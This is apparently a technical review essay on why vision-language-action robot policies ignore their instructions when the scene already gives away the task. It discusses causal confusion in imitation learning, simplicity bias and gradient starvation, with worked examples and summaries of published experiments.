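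It's also debatable whether a good policy should fail here. Someone who asks for the white bowl when the only bowl is black has probably misspoken, and many people would hand over the black one. The demonstrations also contain no refusals, so a policy has had no chance to learn to stop. The spatial changes are more worrying, because "under" means a different result. π0's success fell by 19 points for these instructions in Goal, so the word had some effect, but the success rate doesn't show whether π0 interpreted the word correctly or the change in wording merely disrupted its behavior.

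### Is redundancy the cause?

Every VLA that Grant and colleagues tested with empty prompts on both Object and Goal kept more of its success on Object than on Goal. They conclude that VLAs need language only when the scene is ambiguous. But a policy that follows every instruction it receives would show the same pattern. Without an instruction, it would have to guess the task in Goal, while the scene in Object would still identify the task. The comparison therefore shows that the scene can replace a missing instruction, but not that redundant training data taught the policy to ignore one it was given. The test that gave π0.5 another task's instruction is better evidence, because the policy had an instruction and still followed the layout in most of its Spatial attempts.

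The suites also differ in more than redundancy. Every Object task puts something in a basket, while the Goal tasks include opening a drawer, pushing a plate and turning on a stove. Results also vary between suites with the same redundancy. Instructions are fully redundant in both Object and Spatial, yet without them OpenVLA-OFT scored 96% on Object and 58% on Spatial, while π0.5 scored 32% on Object and 55% on Spatial.

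Grant and colleagues found a similar contrast in Meta-World, where removing the instructions lowered the score of a version of SmolVLA from 85% to 82% on easy tasks and from 62% to 41% on hard ones. They describe the hard tasks as visually ambiguous. But the benchmark's levels are based on difficulty, and a task can be hard to perform even when its purpose is obvious from the scene.

The differences between models are larger still. On Object, where each scene has only one possible task, success without an instruction ranged from 0% for SmolVLA to 96% for OpenVLA-OFT. The models differ in size, pretraining and how they combine text with images, and any of these could contribute to the range.

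The training mix is another possible explanation. OpenVLA-OFT's standard release has a separate network for each suite, while π0.5 has one for all of them. Training only on Object never requires a network to use the words to choose what to do, whereas training that includes the Goal tasks often does. Fei and colleagues' rewriting test provides some evidence against this explanation. A version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four suites lost 14.0 points, compared with 15.6 for the separate networks, so the mix made little difference to how much the wording mattered.

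To isolate the effect of redundancy, researchers would have to train the same network twice on the same Object scenes. One version would learn a single task per scene, as now, and the other would learn to fetch several objects in each scene, with the same total number of demonstrations. They could then ask both versions for an object that neither had fetched in that scene. If only the first version kept going to its usual object, redundancy would be the likely cause. Testing prompts on already trained policies can't replace this experiment, because it leaves the training data unchanged.

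## Causal confusion in imitation learning

Researchers in autonomous driving ran into a related problem long before VLAs existed. Some of their networks predicted a human driver's actions well but drove badly, because they relied on something that accompanied those actions without causing them. The standard account, *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), defines causal confusion as the failure of an imitating policy that has misidentified the causes of the expert's actions. Some recent papers use the same term for robots that ignore instructions. The two problems are similar, but the misleading correlation comes from a different source in each, which affects which remedies can work.

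### The brake light

Suppose two networks learn to drive from the same recordings, but one network's images have the dashboard covered. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both networks reach a low training loss, but only the one that can't see the light drives well, because the other has learned to brake when the light is on.

If a driver brakes for three seconds and the camera records ten frames per second, the light is on in 29 of the 30 braking frames. Braking exactly when the light is on would therefore be wrong only in the first frame of each stop and the first frame after it. But when the network drives the car, the error in the first frame keeps it from braking at all. When a pedestrian appears, the light is off, so the network doesn't brake, and the light stays off.

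In a causal graph, an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. Here the relevant arrows are:

pedestrian → braking now

braking a moment ago → brake light now

The brake light predicts the driver's next action without causing it, because both depend on what happened a moment earlier. De Haan and colleagues call such inputs nuisance variables. To tell them from true causes, we can ask what the expert would do if someone changed one input and left the rest alone. Switching on the brake light by hand wouldn't make the driver brake, but putting a pedestrian in the road would.

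### More information, worse driving

De Haan and colleagues trained pairs of networks on the same demonstrations and gave only one network in each pair the expert's previous action as an extra input. They used MountainCar (in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the Atari games, the previous action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen.

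All the networks predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on held-out demonstrations. But when they were run in the environment, the networks with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to do equally well or failed completely. In Pong, the network given the number had a lower validation loss but still scored worse. A network can easily come to rely on the previous action because it predicts the next one well. In MountainCar, it provided 0.65 bits of information about the next action, while the two real causes provided 0.38 and 0.71 bits.

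The researchers had added the nuisance variable to these tasks deliberately. For a more natural case, they reproduce results from Dequan Wang and colleagues, who trained driving networks in the video game GTA-V. Both networks saw the road from above, and one also received the car's past positions:

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out driving (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
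| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

With history, the network predicted human driving better but drove only about half as far. Overfitting can't explain this, because it would have made the held-out predictions worse. (Perplexity over a finite list of actions can't be below 1, so the first row probably shows some other form of the loss.) The collision figures vary a lot. We can't tell from these numbers which part of the history caused the worse driving, though the car's own recent actions are the obvious candidate.

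### Training on every mask

The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose is to find out by experiment which inputs the policy should use. It has three steps:

1. Divide the observation into n separate features. For the Atari games, another network compresses each image into 30 or 50 numbers, and its training encourages each number to track a different aspect of the scene.
2. Train one network to work with any subset of the features. A mask G is a list of n zeros and ones. For each training example, the computer draws a random mask, sets the masked features to zero, and gives the network both the result and the mask. The policy is π_G(o) = f(o ⊙ G, G), where ⊙ multiplies each feature by its zero or one. A single network then contains 2ⁿ policies.
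3. Choose a mask, using either trial runs or an expert's answers.

In each trial run, the agent plays an episode using one mask and records the total reward. Thirty features allow about a billion masks, too many to try, so the agent uses a linear model to estimate how much each feature helps or hurts and favors masks with high predicted reward. If the agent queries an expert instead, it collects the situations where the masked policies disagree most, asks the expert what to do in them, and keeps the mask that best matches the answers.

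With trial runs, the agent found the correct inputs within tens of episodes in MountainCar and Hopper, and in Pong and UpNDown it matched a network that had never seen the previous action. Expert queries helped in MountainCar and Hopper but not in the Atari games. The method also needs inputs that are cleanly divided into features. Scrambling MountainCar's three inputs so that each number mixed all of them lowered the reward after 20 expert queries from −140 to −165.

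The usual statistical test on demonstrations checks whether a feature adds information about the action once the previous observation and action are known. This test could not have replaced the experiments in MountainCar. All three inputs, including the two real causes, added less than 0.03 bits because the car's current state follows from its previous state and action.

De Haan and colleagues mention in a footnote that a constant goal causes the same difficulty. If the previous observation already included the goal, seeing it again adds no information. The test would therefore indicate that the goal has no effect on the expert's actions, even if the expert follows the goal perfectly.

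### Copying the last action

In all of these experiments by de Haan and colleagues, the nuisance variable is the expert's previous action. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call this version of causal confusion the copycat problem. They expect it when an expert's actions change slowly and the policy can infer the last action from its input, which is often possible when the input includes several recent frames.

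Their example is a car waiting at a red light. A policy that repeats the previous action is right at every moment except when the light turns green, so its training loss is low, but the car never starts moving. That moment has little effect on a loss averaged over all frames, and the same is true of a decision point in a goal-conditioned task.

To check whether imitators copy their previous actions, Wen and colleagues tested six simulated robots whose inputs showed joint positions but not velocities. They measured how well the previous nine actions predicted the next one. In all six tasks, the imitators' actions were easier to predict than the expert's. In Hopper, the prediction error for the imitators was about an eighth of that for the expert. Some imitators trained to copy a running robot never started to move.

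But the history was also useful. Five of the six robots did better with two frames than with one, probably because two frames reveal velocity. Removing the history would prevent copying but also discard information the robot needs.

Wen and colleagues therefore tried to remove only the harmful part. They trained a second network to predict the previous action from the policy's internal summary of its input, and they trained the policy to make that prediction fail. The second network also received the current action, so that the policy was not trained to discard information that the two actions share. They also added a penalty to limit the total information in the summary. In Hopper, the average reward rose from 293 to 1,086, compared with 1,780 for the expert. The improvement was not significant with image inputs.

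Newer robot policies may not have the same problem, and whether past actions help or hurt depends on the task. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) studies diffusion policies, which generate a movement by gradually transforming random noise, and reports that their actions depended less on past actions than the expert's did. In *Memory Without Curation* (2026), adding past actions to a robot's visual history raised average success from 60.6% to 68.4%, with gains on tasks where the robot has to remember what it has already moved or pressed.

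### The causal graph of an ignored goal

The brake light is an effect of the expert's own earlier action. When a scene gives away the task, the correlation instead comes from the person collecting the data, who chooses a task, arranges the scene for it and assigns the instruction:

task choice → scene → action

task choice → instruction → action

For the white and brown tables, part of the first chain is missing, because the color of the table does not affect where the demonstrator puts the cube. The color predicts the side only because the collector's choice determined both the color and the instruction. Statisticians call such a common cause a confounder. They would normally deal with it by comparing cases that have the same instruction but different tables, but there are no such cases when redundancy is complete.

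| | Brake light | Ignored goal |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the misleading cue | The expert's earlier action | The collector's choice of task |
| What the policy should use | The pedestrian | The instruction and the positions of objects |
| What breaks the correlation | The policy's own driving | A person asking for something else |
| Do ordinary trial runs reveal the problem? | Yes | No, only crossed cases do |
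| Does hiding the cue help? | Yes | Only if the robot doesn't need it to act |

The fourth row is a problem for the remedy of trying different masks. A policy that relies on the brake light soon fails on the road, so a few trial runs are enough to reject it. But a robot that follows the table succeeds on every familiar pairing, so comparing rewards can't identify the better mask until the trials include crossed cases. Anyone able to set up those cases could also record demonstrations of them, which would break the correlation in the training data.

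The last row matters even more for real scenes. In LIBERO's Object suite, a particular arrangement of groceries may always appear with "put the ketchup in the basket". The policy shouldn't use that arrangement to decide what to fetch, but it needs to see the ketchup to work out how to fetch it, and a mask removes the ketchup for both purposes.

Two tests confirm that VLAs depend heavily on the image. *DeRail* replaced it with a constant average image, which reduced success on LIBERO to nearly zero even though the objects barely move between attempts. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) degraded the camera images, and OpenVLA-OFT's success in the Goal suite fell from 97% to 11% with the original instruction. It also confirmed that OpenVLA-OFT ignores a swapped instruction where the layout predicts the task.

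This double role of the scene also makes spurious correlations harder to define. *InSpire* (2025) defines them as statistical links between actions and factors that are irrelevant to the task. This definition covers the color of the table. But the ketchup is relevant to the task in every demonstration recorded in its scene, so those demonstrations contain no evidence that it is a misleading cue.

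*CofactVLA* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also describes ignored instructions as causal confusion, but uses a different causal graph. In that graph, the image affects a "visual confounder", such as a familiar layout, which then affects the action. The graph leaves out the collector's choice of task. Because the "visual confounder" lies between the image and the action, it is a mediator rather than a confounder.

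They attribute the problem to an imbalance between detailed images and short instructions. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Goal suite has the same imbalance and VLAs use their instructions there. Their graph also affects how they measure the bias. They run the policy without an instruction, but its behavior will then include legitimate effects of the scene, such as avoiding an obstacle.

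### When the arm reveals the goal

The two problems meet once the robot starts to move. Even in the Goal suite, where the first image leaves the task open, the arm's position soon gives it away, as the agent's position does past the junction of the T-shaped maze:

instruction → earlier actions → position of the arm

Like the brake light, the arm's position is an effect of what the expert has already done. Recording many tasks in one scene doesn't remove this cue, because the arm still moves toward the goal in each demonstration. A policy's early mistakes could also reinforce themselves. If the arm first drifts toward the wrong object, the next images will resemble demonstrations of the wrong task.

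Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Causeway*, measured how the instruction's influence changes during an attempt. They held the observation fixed, swapped the instruction, and compared the policy's movements. In π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT and GR00T N1.5, the difference shrank by one to two orders of magnitude as the arm approached an object. We would expect a large difference there if the policies were following their instructions, because a hand beside the bowl should close for "pick up the bowl" and move away for "turn on the stove".

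They also mapped which tasks OpenVLA-OFT could still begin from different points in an attempt. From the starting position, it could reach the right object for all ten instructions. Near the end of the approach to the bowl, only the four bowl instructions still worked, and near the bottle, only the two bottle instructions did. In one attempt, the number of instructions that worked fell from ten to two, then rose to four. This suggests that the arm's position matters more than elapsed time.

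When Wang and colleagues changed the instruction during or after a task, the three policies completed the new task only 3% to 26% of the time. Moving the arm to a position from the new task's demonstrations restored normal success as long as the scene hadn't changed much, so the policies could still do the new task. Missing demonstrations of the route between tasks can't fully explain the failures either, because a policy that had only failed to learn the route should still respond to the new instruction, and these policies hardly responded.

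*DeRail* also reports that after a switch, policies sometimes drifted toward a third task that neither instruction had named, which suggests that they were following the current position rather than a memory of the first instruction. Inside π0.5, the differences between instructions remained clear throughout the part that processes language but became much weaker in the part that generates movements.

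Withholding the robot's joint readings may not stop a policy from ignoring its goal, because a camera can still show where the arm is. *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025) reports that policies without these readings did much better when objects were in new places, with success rising from 0% to 85% at new heights and from 6% to 64% at new horizontal positions. However, the policies with joint readings had failed because they overfit to particular trajectories, not because they ignored their goals.

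Removing one cue can also lead a policy to use another. In the drone controller *Aero-VPA* (2026), the policy had learned to copy its last velocity command. Without that command as input, it relied on the measured velocity instead. In *FAVR* (2026), a robot has to remember where a person has moved some cups. *FAVR* keeps the robot's arm still while the robot watches, because otherwise the robot could lean toward the correct side and later use its pose as a reminder.

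### Gaze, markers and random starting states

More recent remedies use human data to identify which parts of the scene matter. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, record where the demonstrator looks and add a training term that makes the network's image features most active in those places. They use gaze only in training, so the finished policy needs no eye tracker. They assume that the demonstrator's gaze doesn't depend on misleading cues, though they acknowledge that people do get distracted.

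Across 15 Atari games, GABRIL improved on behavioral cloning by an average of 13%, or 27% when the screen also showed the previous action. The next-best method with a similar training term improved on it by 5% and 13%, respectively. In a driving simulator, GABRIL improved the driving score by about 8% on both familiar and new routes. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say their method isn't designed for the copycat problem, where the misleading correlation extends over time.

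None of these policies has a separate goal input, and adding gaze wouldn't by itself make a policy use one. Gaze might make the network less likely to rely on the table color, since people tend to watch the cube and the mat. But gaze also depends on the task, since someone fetching the ketchup looks at the ketchup. If each scene has only one task, the network can learn both where to look and what to do from the scene alone.

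In *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), people attach markers to the important objects and describe what they are doing as they demonstrate a task. The computer blacks out everything else in the images and trains a policy on what remains. It then trains another network to extract the same features from the full images, so the robot needs neither markers nor speech after training.

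One test of CIVIL resembles the case of the white and brown tables. A robot had to stir vegetables or scoop meat, depending on what was in the pan. In training, there was always a tomato can near the pan when it held vegetables and a sauce bottle when it held meat. CIVIL did better than two other methods on this task and on three other tasks where a distracting object had appeared with the right one in training.

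In a separate study, ten people taught a robot to put a cup under a coffee machine. With the same amount of teaching time, the policy trained with CIVIL succeeded in over 77% of tests, compared with about 40% for behavioral cloning. This is encouraging because people teaching with CIVIL spent some of that time on markers and speech, which left less time for demonstrations.

CIVIL uses language to explain a demonstration, not to tell the trained robot which task to do. Applying it unchanged to a goal-conditioned policy could make the problem worse. Suppose ten tasks share a table with ten objects. The full image doesn't reveal the task, but masking everything except the ketchup and the basket would, so a policy trained on the masked images wouldn't need the instruction. The second network would also need to receive the instruction, because it would have to extract different features from the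 same full image depending on the task.

Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, use random starting states instead of human explanations to find misleading features. They look for these features at the first step because the expert's actions affect everything afterward. They draw the starting state at random so that no hidden cause can link it to a nuisance feature. They then mask a feature if no part of the starting state is correlated with both that feature and the expert's next few actions.

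With unlimited data and some assumptions about the expert and the system, this method provably almost never masks a feature that the expert uses. In a pole-balancing task, it correctly removed a colored square that showed the previous action, and the policy did nearly as well as one trained with the square covered by hand. In a task with a two-jointed arm, a gap remained, probably because the features were not cleanly separated.

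The arm task nearly has a goal input, because the arm has to reach a dot whose position is part of the random starting state. The same approach would work for the white and brown tables if the collector chose the table color independently of the instruction, because the color would then be unrelated to the demonstrator's actions and the test would mask it. With the usual pairing, the color would still predict the actions, and the test would keep it as a possible cause.

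## Simplicity bias: why the scene is often learned first

When the scene always predicts the task, a policy can fit the demonstrations using either the scene or the instruction, so something other than the demonstrations must determine which one it uses. The usual explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to rely on the simplest features that fit the data. Experiments on small classification problems support it well. For simplicity bias to explain why robots ignore instructions, however, the scene must be the simpler cue, and whether it is can differ from one pair of inputs to the next.

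### Predictive features and available ones

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the right answer in the training data, and availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. With the white and brown tables, table color and the instruction are both perfectly predictive, but they may differ in availability.

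Predictivity is easy to calculate, but availability is harder because researchers disagree about what makes a feature simple. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, lists several competing definitions, including the number of straight pieces in the boundary between two classes, the number of parameters a model needs, and how well a linear probe can read the feature before training. Paren expects these definitions to mostly agree outside artificial examples.

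Availability explains nothing if the only evidence that the scene was more available is that the network used it. The experiments below avoid this circularity by setting or measuring availability separately.

### One easy feature and many hard ones

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures how simple a feature is by the number of straight cuts needed to separate the classes. A linear feature needs one cut, since one class lies above zero and the other below. In a "5-slab" feature, the classes alternate in five bands, so separating them takes four. The main dataset had 50 features, one linear and 49 5-slab, and each predicted the label perfectly.

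After training, the researchers shuffled some of the features between test examples, which creates crossed cases. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the networks to guessing. Shuffling all the slab features at once changed nothing, even with 249 of them. The networks could learn the slabs, because they reached 100% accuracy when trained on the same number of examples without the linear feature.

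Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in images that joined a handwritten 0 to a car, or a handwritten 1 to a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, though one of them could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicle images alone. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a method that finds networks that do use the vehicle in this dataset. The reliance on the digit therefore comes from ordinary training rather than from a limit on what networks can represent.

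Networks can rely on an easy feature even when a harder one is more predictive. In another test, the linear feature could give at most 95% accuracy and every 7-slab feature 100%. The networks used only the linear feature and scored about 95% on new data. On the training data they scored 98% to 99.9%, so they had apparently memorised most of the examples where the linear feature failed. A robot policy might likewise memorise a handful of crossed demonstrations as exceptions without learning to use the instruction.

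The slabs are a rather extreme case, though. A scene that predicts the task 95% of the time could displace a perfectly reliable instruction in this way only if the instruction were much harder to extract.

### Color, shape and size

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) used more natural features. They generated images of objects in ten shapes, ten colors and ten textures, and trained networks on data in which two of these features each determined the label. They then tested how well a linear probe could read each feature from the networks' internal activations.

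When color and shape both gave the answer, color could be read from the trained network almost perfectly, and shape much less well. In some layers, shape was harder to read than before training. When shape and texture both gave the answer, shape was easier to read. The order (color, shape, texture) held in two architectures and matched the order of readability in networks with random weights. If that carries over to robot policies, a table's color would be among the most available visual cues.

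A network doesn't necessarily use a readable feature, so Hermann and Lampinen also measured use directly in a simpler problem. The input was 32 binary digits. Half of them carried an easy feature that a linear rule could extract, and the other half carried a hard one that required combining digits nonlinearly. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. The network used the hard feature when the easy one was nearly uninformative, but it relied more on the easy one when that feature matched the label 80% of the time.

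Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues varied a feature's availability without changing how well it predicted the label. Each example contained two numbers, and the researchers could make either one larger by multiplying it by a constant. Both numbers were informative, so some reliance on both was reasonable, and the researchers compared each network's reliance with that of the best possible classifier. When the less predictive number (85% against 90%) was 64 times larger, networks relied on it more than the best classifier did, and the excess was greater in deeper networks.

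The image experiments used the size of an object instead. Each picture contained a circle and a square, and each shape's color helped predict the label. An image network relied too much on the circle when it was larger than the square, even if the circle's color was less predictive. In photographs of birds, shrinking the background or removing its color helped networks recognize birds against the wrong background.

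Gerigk and colleagues put a blue towel behind every purple cup. The towel may have had the same effect on SmolVLA, because it made the cue bigger without adding any information.

### Does this hold beyond toy problems?

Most of these demonstrations use artificial or partly artificial data because, as Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, there is no general, rigorous definition of a "feature". In ordinary photographs or robot recordings, it isn't clear what counts as one.

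Frequency may matter as well as simplicity. *Position* (2026) raises the possibility that networks are really biased toward patterns that occur unusually often, and that simple patterns happen to be common. *Representation biases* (2025) reports that both simpler and more common features tend to be learned first. It also reports that training a network on the hard feature beforehand narrows the gap between hard and easy features in its internal activations, though learning order doesn't account for the whole gap. This matters for VLAs because, after language pretraining, they don't have to learn from scratch what "left" means, but they do have to learn to connect it to a movement.

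Architecture may matter too. Paren compared transformers, the type of network behind most VLAs, with plain multilayer networks. The task was to determine whether an odd number of certain binary digits were 1, with no indication of which digits counted. Longer strings made this harder. The transformers performed better with noisy labels but had trouble learning the task on longer strings even with plenty of data, while the plain networks kept improving as the data grew. Paren interprets this as a stronger simplicity bias in transformers. But the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used different training settings, so architecture may not be the only cause.

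### When does more data help?

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to weigh simplicity against predictivity. They treat a network as if it were looking for the shortest description of its training data. The cost of a rule is

bits needed to describe the rule + N × extra bits per example,

where N is the number of examples and the extra bits measure how much worse the rule predicts than the best possible one. With little data, the first term dominates and a simple shortcut wins. With more data, a complex but accurate rule can pay for itself. They tested this on colored handwritten digits and report that networks switched features in the order that the theory predicts.

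For the two tables, complete redundancy means that both rules predict perfectly, so the second term is zero for both. The shorter rule is therefore preferred, however many demonstrations of the same kind are added.

Suppose that the instruction rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the table rule. This number is invented, and the real difference could even be negative. If 2%, 10% or 50% of demonstrations are crossed, ignoring the instruction adds 0.14, 0.47 or 1 bit to the encoding of each choice, so the instruction rule would give the shorter total description after about 7,100, 2,100 or 1,000 demonstrations. A small percentage of crossed demonstrations could therefore be enough to favor the instruction rule in a large dataset but not in a small one. Real networks only approximate this ideal, so the trend is more reliable than the numbers.

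Marty and colleagues also predict that with enough data, a network can switch from a robust rule to a more complicated one that relies on details of the training environments, if those details improve its predictions.

### Features that lie further apart

Xing and colleagues use a linear model to explain why robot policies might learn the scene first when their data come from several laboratories. Let u be something relevant to the task, such as the instruction, and v something irrelevant, such as the camera viewpoint, both shifted to average zero. The policy is

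action = w₁u + w₂v + b,

and both weights start at zero. With squared error, the first training step changes w₁ in proportion to the covariance of u with the correct action, and w₂ in proportion to the covariance of v with it. If the viewpoints in two sub-datasets move t times further apart, the second covariance grows about t times. The weight on the viewpoint then grows t times faster at first.

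For example, suppose that in one sub-dataset the instruction u is 1, the viewpoint v is 3, and the correct action is 1, and that in the other all three have the opposite sign. Each training step changes w₂ three times as much as w₁, and training ends at w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.3. The viewpoint then contributes 0.9 of the action and the instruction 0.1. In a crossed case with u = 1 and v = −3, the output is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the policy follows the viewpoint.

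Many VLAs, including the π0 that Xing and colleagues trained, use a version of the Adam optimiser, which adjusts each weight's step to the size of its recent gradients. In this example, Adam would change both weights equally and end with 0.25 for each. The viewpoint would still contribute 75% of the action, so Adam would weaken the bias but not remove it.

The final weights depend on complete redundancy. If some demonstrations break the pairing and the correct action always follows u, the only solution with zero loss is w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. The model may learn the viewpoint first, but enough training removes its influence. This probably explains why Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues found little bias in linear networks. Their two features sometimes disagreed, so there was a single best linear classifier, and making a feature larger only made its best weight smaller. They also proved, for a simplified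 model of wide networks, that a feature's size biases networks with ReLUs, a common nonlinear unit, but not linear networks.

That proof assumes very little variation within each class. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, drop this assumption and find that even a fully trained linear network gives more weight to features of the larger groups in its data. For example, suppose there are four groups, each with a variance of 1, whose average inputs are at right angles to each other and have a squared length of 4. By their formula, the network's output for a typical member of a group has size 0.64 if the group makes up 45% of the data, but only 0.17 if it makes up 5%. Both would be 1 if there were no variation inside the groups. Crossed demonstrations are usually a small group, so this weighting could keep their influence low.

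Xing and colleagues use their argument to explain why policies trained on Open X-Embodiment rely on images more than instructions, since images from different laboratories are further apart than instructions from different laboratories. This step is weak because the image and text distances come from different pretrained networks and so aren't directly comparable. A robot policy also has its own encoders. Doubling the size of its instruction vectors would double the distances between them without changing the information they carry.

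They also tested the effect of distance on LIBERO's Spatial suite. Two groups of tasks each had their own range of camera angles, and moving the ranges closer together reduced shortcuts in all three policies. As with the wider ranges of viewpoints, lower redundancy can't explain the improvement as long as the two ranges don't overlap. But the crossed viewpoints probably also became more like the instructed task's training viewpoints. The policies, one of which had no language input, could also pass without reading the instruction, because there was only one bowl and its position identified the task too.

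### Is a policy that ignores instructions simpler?

In *APT*, Xu and colleagues argue that a vision-only policy is simpler because it doesn't depend on the instruction. In the experiments above, though, the simpler features took less work to turn inputs into an answer, but they didn't use fewer inputs. Hermann and Lampinen's easy and hard features each used 16 binary digits, and Shah and colleagues' linear and slab features each used one number.

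In the two-table example, each rule needs a choice between two options, plus the position of the cube, so neither is obviously simpler. With 50 scenes and 50 tasks, the vision-only policy has to store which task goes with each scene. A policy that uses the instruction "put the X in the basket" can handle many of those tasks with one rule, so it may be simpler.

The argument works better when the scene doesn't fully determine the task, so that ignoring the goal increases the loss. A policy that always did the most common task in each scene could be very simple, with a slightly higher loss.

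Xu and colleagues also think policies have an incentive to ignore language because each recording contains many images but only one instruction. This imbalance could just as well make language easier to learn from, because the words stay the same at every step while the image keeps changing. Their remedy leaves out instructions while first training the part of the policy that produces actions, then adds them later. The resulting policies followed new instructions better, so learning from the scene first doesn't always cause a policy to ignore its goal.

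### Comparing a particular goal with a particular scene

A colored background is an easy cue to learn. It fills much of the image, it hardly changes during an attempt, and its color is easy to read even from an untrained network's features. To use an instruction such as "put the ketchup in the basket", a policy has to process the sentence, find the matching object and direct the arm to it. When either cue could identify the task, the policy will probably rely on the background.

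In other pairs, the goal may be easier to learn than the scene. A task number is just a single digit in a fixed position, so it could easily be more available than a subtle difference in how ten objects are arranged. A model that has already learned language may also separate "left" from "right" easily. But a goal given as a set of examples is much harder to interpret. In the sine-wave test by Yin and colleagues, the network ignored its examples and followed a simple code in the query.

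Before training a policy, engineers could follow Hermann and Lampinen and check how well a linear probe identifies the task from the starting network's image features, and then from its instruction features. They could also compare how quickly the network learns from each input alone. *Characterizing and overcoming the greedy nature of learning* (2022) proposes that networks with several kinds of input rely mainly on the one they learn from fastest. That input need not be the most useful. In an example in *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025), a network first learned from the sensor that reduced its loss less.

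Both measurements have to use the network the engineers intend to train, because pretraining can make a cue easy for one model and hard for another. Even then, a probe can't measure how hard it is to turn the instruction into the right movement.

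## Gradient starvation: why the goal signal stops being learned

Simplicity bias can explain why a policy learns to recognise the scene before it learns to use its instruction. It doesn't explain why the policy fails to learn the instruction later, since training usually continues long after the policy can recognise the scene easily. One proposed explanation is gradient starvation, in which a feature that has already reduced the training loss slows the learning of another. The mechanism is clear in small models, but there is little direct evidence that it happens in robot policies.

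### Learning mostly from mistakes

Gradient descent changes a network's weights most in response to examples that the network gets wrong. Once the network handles an example correctly and confidently, that example has almost no further effect, even if it contains other useful features.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" in a setting where some features are more frequent than others. Suppose that every example of a class contains feature A, a tenth of them also contain feature B, and neither feature occurs in the other class. Either feature alone is then enough to identify the class. But if training stops once the network is 99.99% confident about every example in the class, it can be at most 72% confident about an example that contains only B. The proof covers a small network under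 strong simplifying assumptions.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues also brightened photographs of dogs, darkened photographs of cats and trained a network to tell them apart. It scored 100% on altered test images and 43.2% on unaltered ones. They conclude that brightness had starved every other feature of gradient. However, brightness is also much simpler than the shape of an animal, so simplicity bias predicts the same result.

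### A model with two features

The robot with white and brown tables is a simpler case. Suppose a model has only two inputs, a scene feature that is 3 or −3 and a goal feature that is 1 or −1, where positive values mean "left". The scene feature is larger in magnitude because it represents a cue that is easier to learn from. The model computes a weighted sum x of the two features and chooses left with probability σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

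The margin m is the sum x when the correct answer is left, and −x when it is right, so a large positive margin means a confident correct answer. With log loss, each training step changes the weights in proportion to

scene weight: 3 · σ(−m)

goal weight: 1 · σ(−m).

If both weights start at zero and the two features always agree, the weights keep a 3:1 ratio and the scene supplies 90% of the margin, as in the earlier regression example based on Xing and colleagues' argument. At a margin of 5, the scene contributes 4.5 and the goal 0.5. In a crossed case the two contributions oppose each other, so the margin in favor of the goal is 0.5 − 4.5 = −4, and the model follows the goal with probability 0.018.

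By then σ(−m) has fallen from 0.5 to 0.0067, so each update is about 75 times smaller than at the start, and the goal weight has almost stopped rising. Doubling the weight from 0.5 to 1 would take about 145 times as much training in total. The extra training wouldn't help, because the scene would then contribute 9, and the policy would follow the goal in a crossed case with probability 0.0003.

Without the scene feature, the amount of training that produced a margin of 5 would have raised the goal weight to 2.6 instead of 0.5. Starvation causes that difference. The scene's 90% share comes instead from the sizes of the two features and is present from the first step.

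### What the theorem covers

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) defines the term formally for very wide networks, whose outputs are nearly linear in their weights, on problems with two classes. The paper divides what such a network can learn into separate directions, called features, each with its own strength. Feature A starves feature B if making A stronger reduces the network's response to B at the end of training.

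The paper's main theorem is about two features that occur together in the training examples. When a network is trained with log loss and weight decay, increasing the strength of the stronger feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. The proof assumes that the features overlap only slightly.

This definition compares trained networks, whereas the 2018 account describes the training process. The two-feature model satisfies the definition. With a weight decay of 0.01, the goal weight settles at 3.4 if there is no scene feature, 2.0 if the scene feature has size 1, and 0.5 if it has size 3. The theorem doesn't apply to complete redundancy, though, because two inputs that always agree form a single feature in Pezeshki and colleagues' sense.

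They also show starvation in an ordinary small network trained to separate two groups of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After they moved the groups just far enough apart for a straight line to fit between them, the network ignored the vertical coordinate. Longer training, weight decay and the Adam optimiser made no difference.

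### How starvation differs from simplicity bias

Simplicity bias concerns which features a network favours, while starvation concerns how learning one feature affects the learning of others. In the two-feature model, starvation can occur without simplicity bias. If both features had size 1, the model would favour neither, but learning each one would still slow the learning of the other. After the same amount of training as before, each weight would be 1.7, compared with 2.6 if the model had only one feature.

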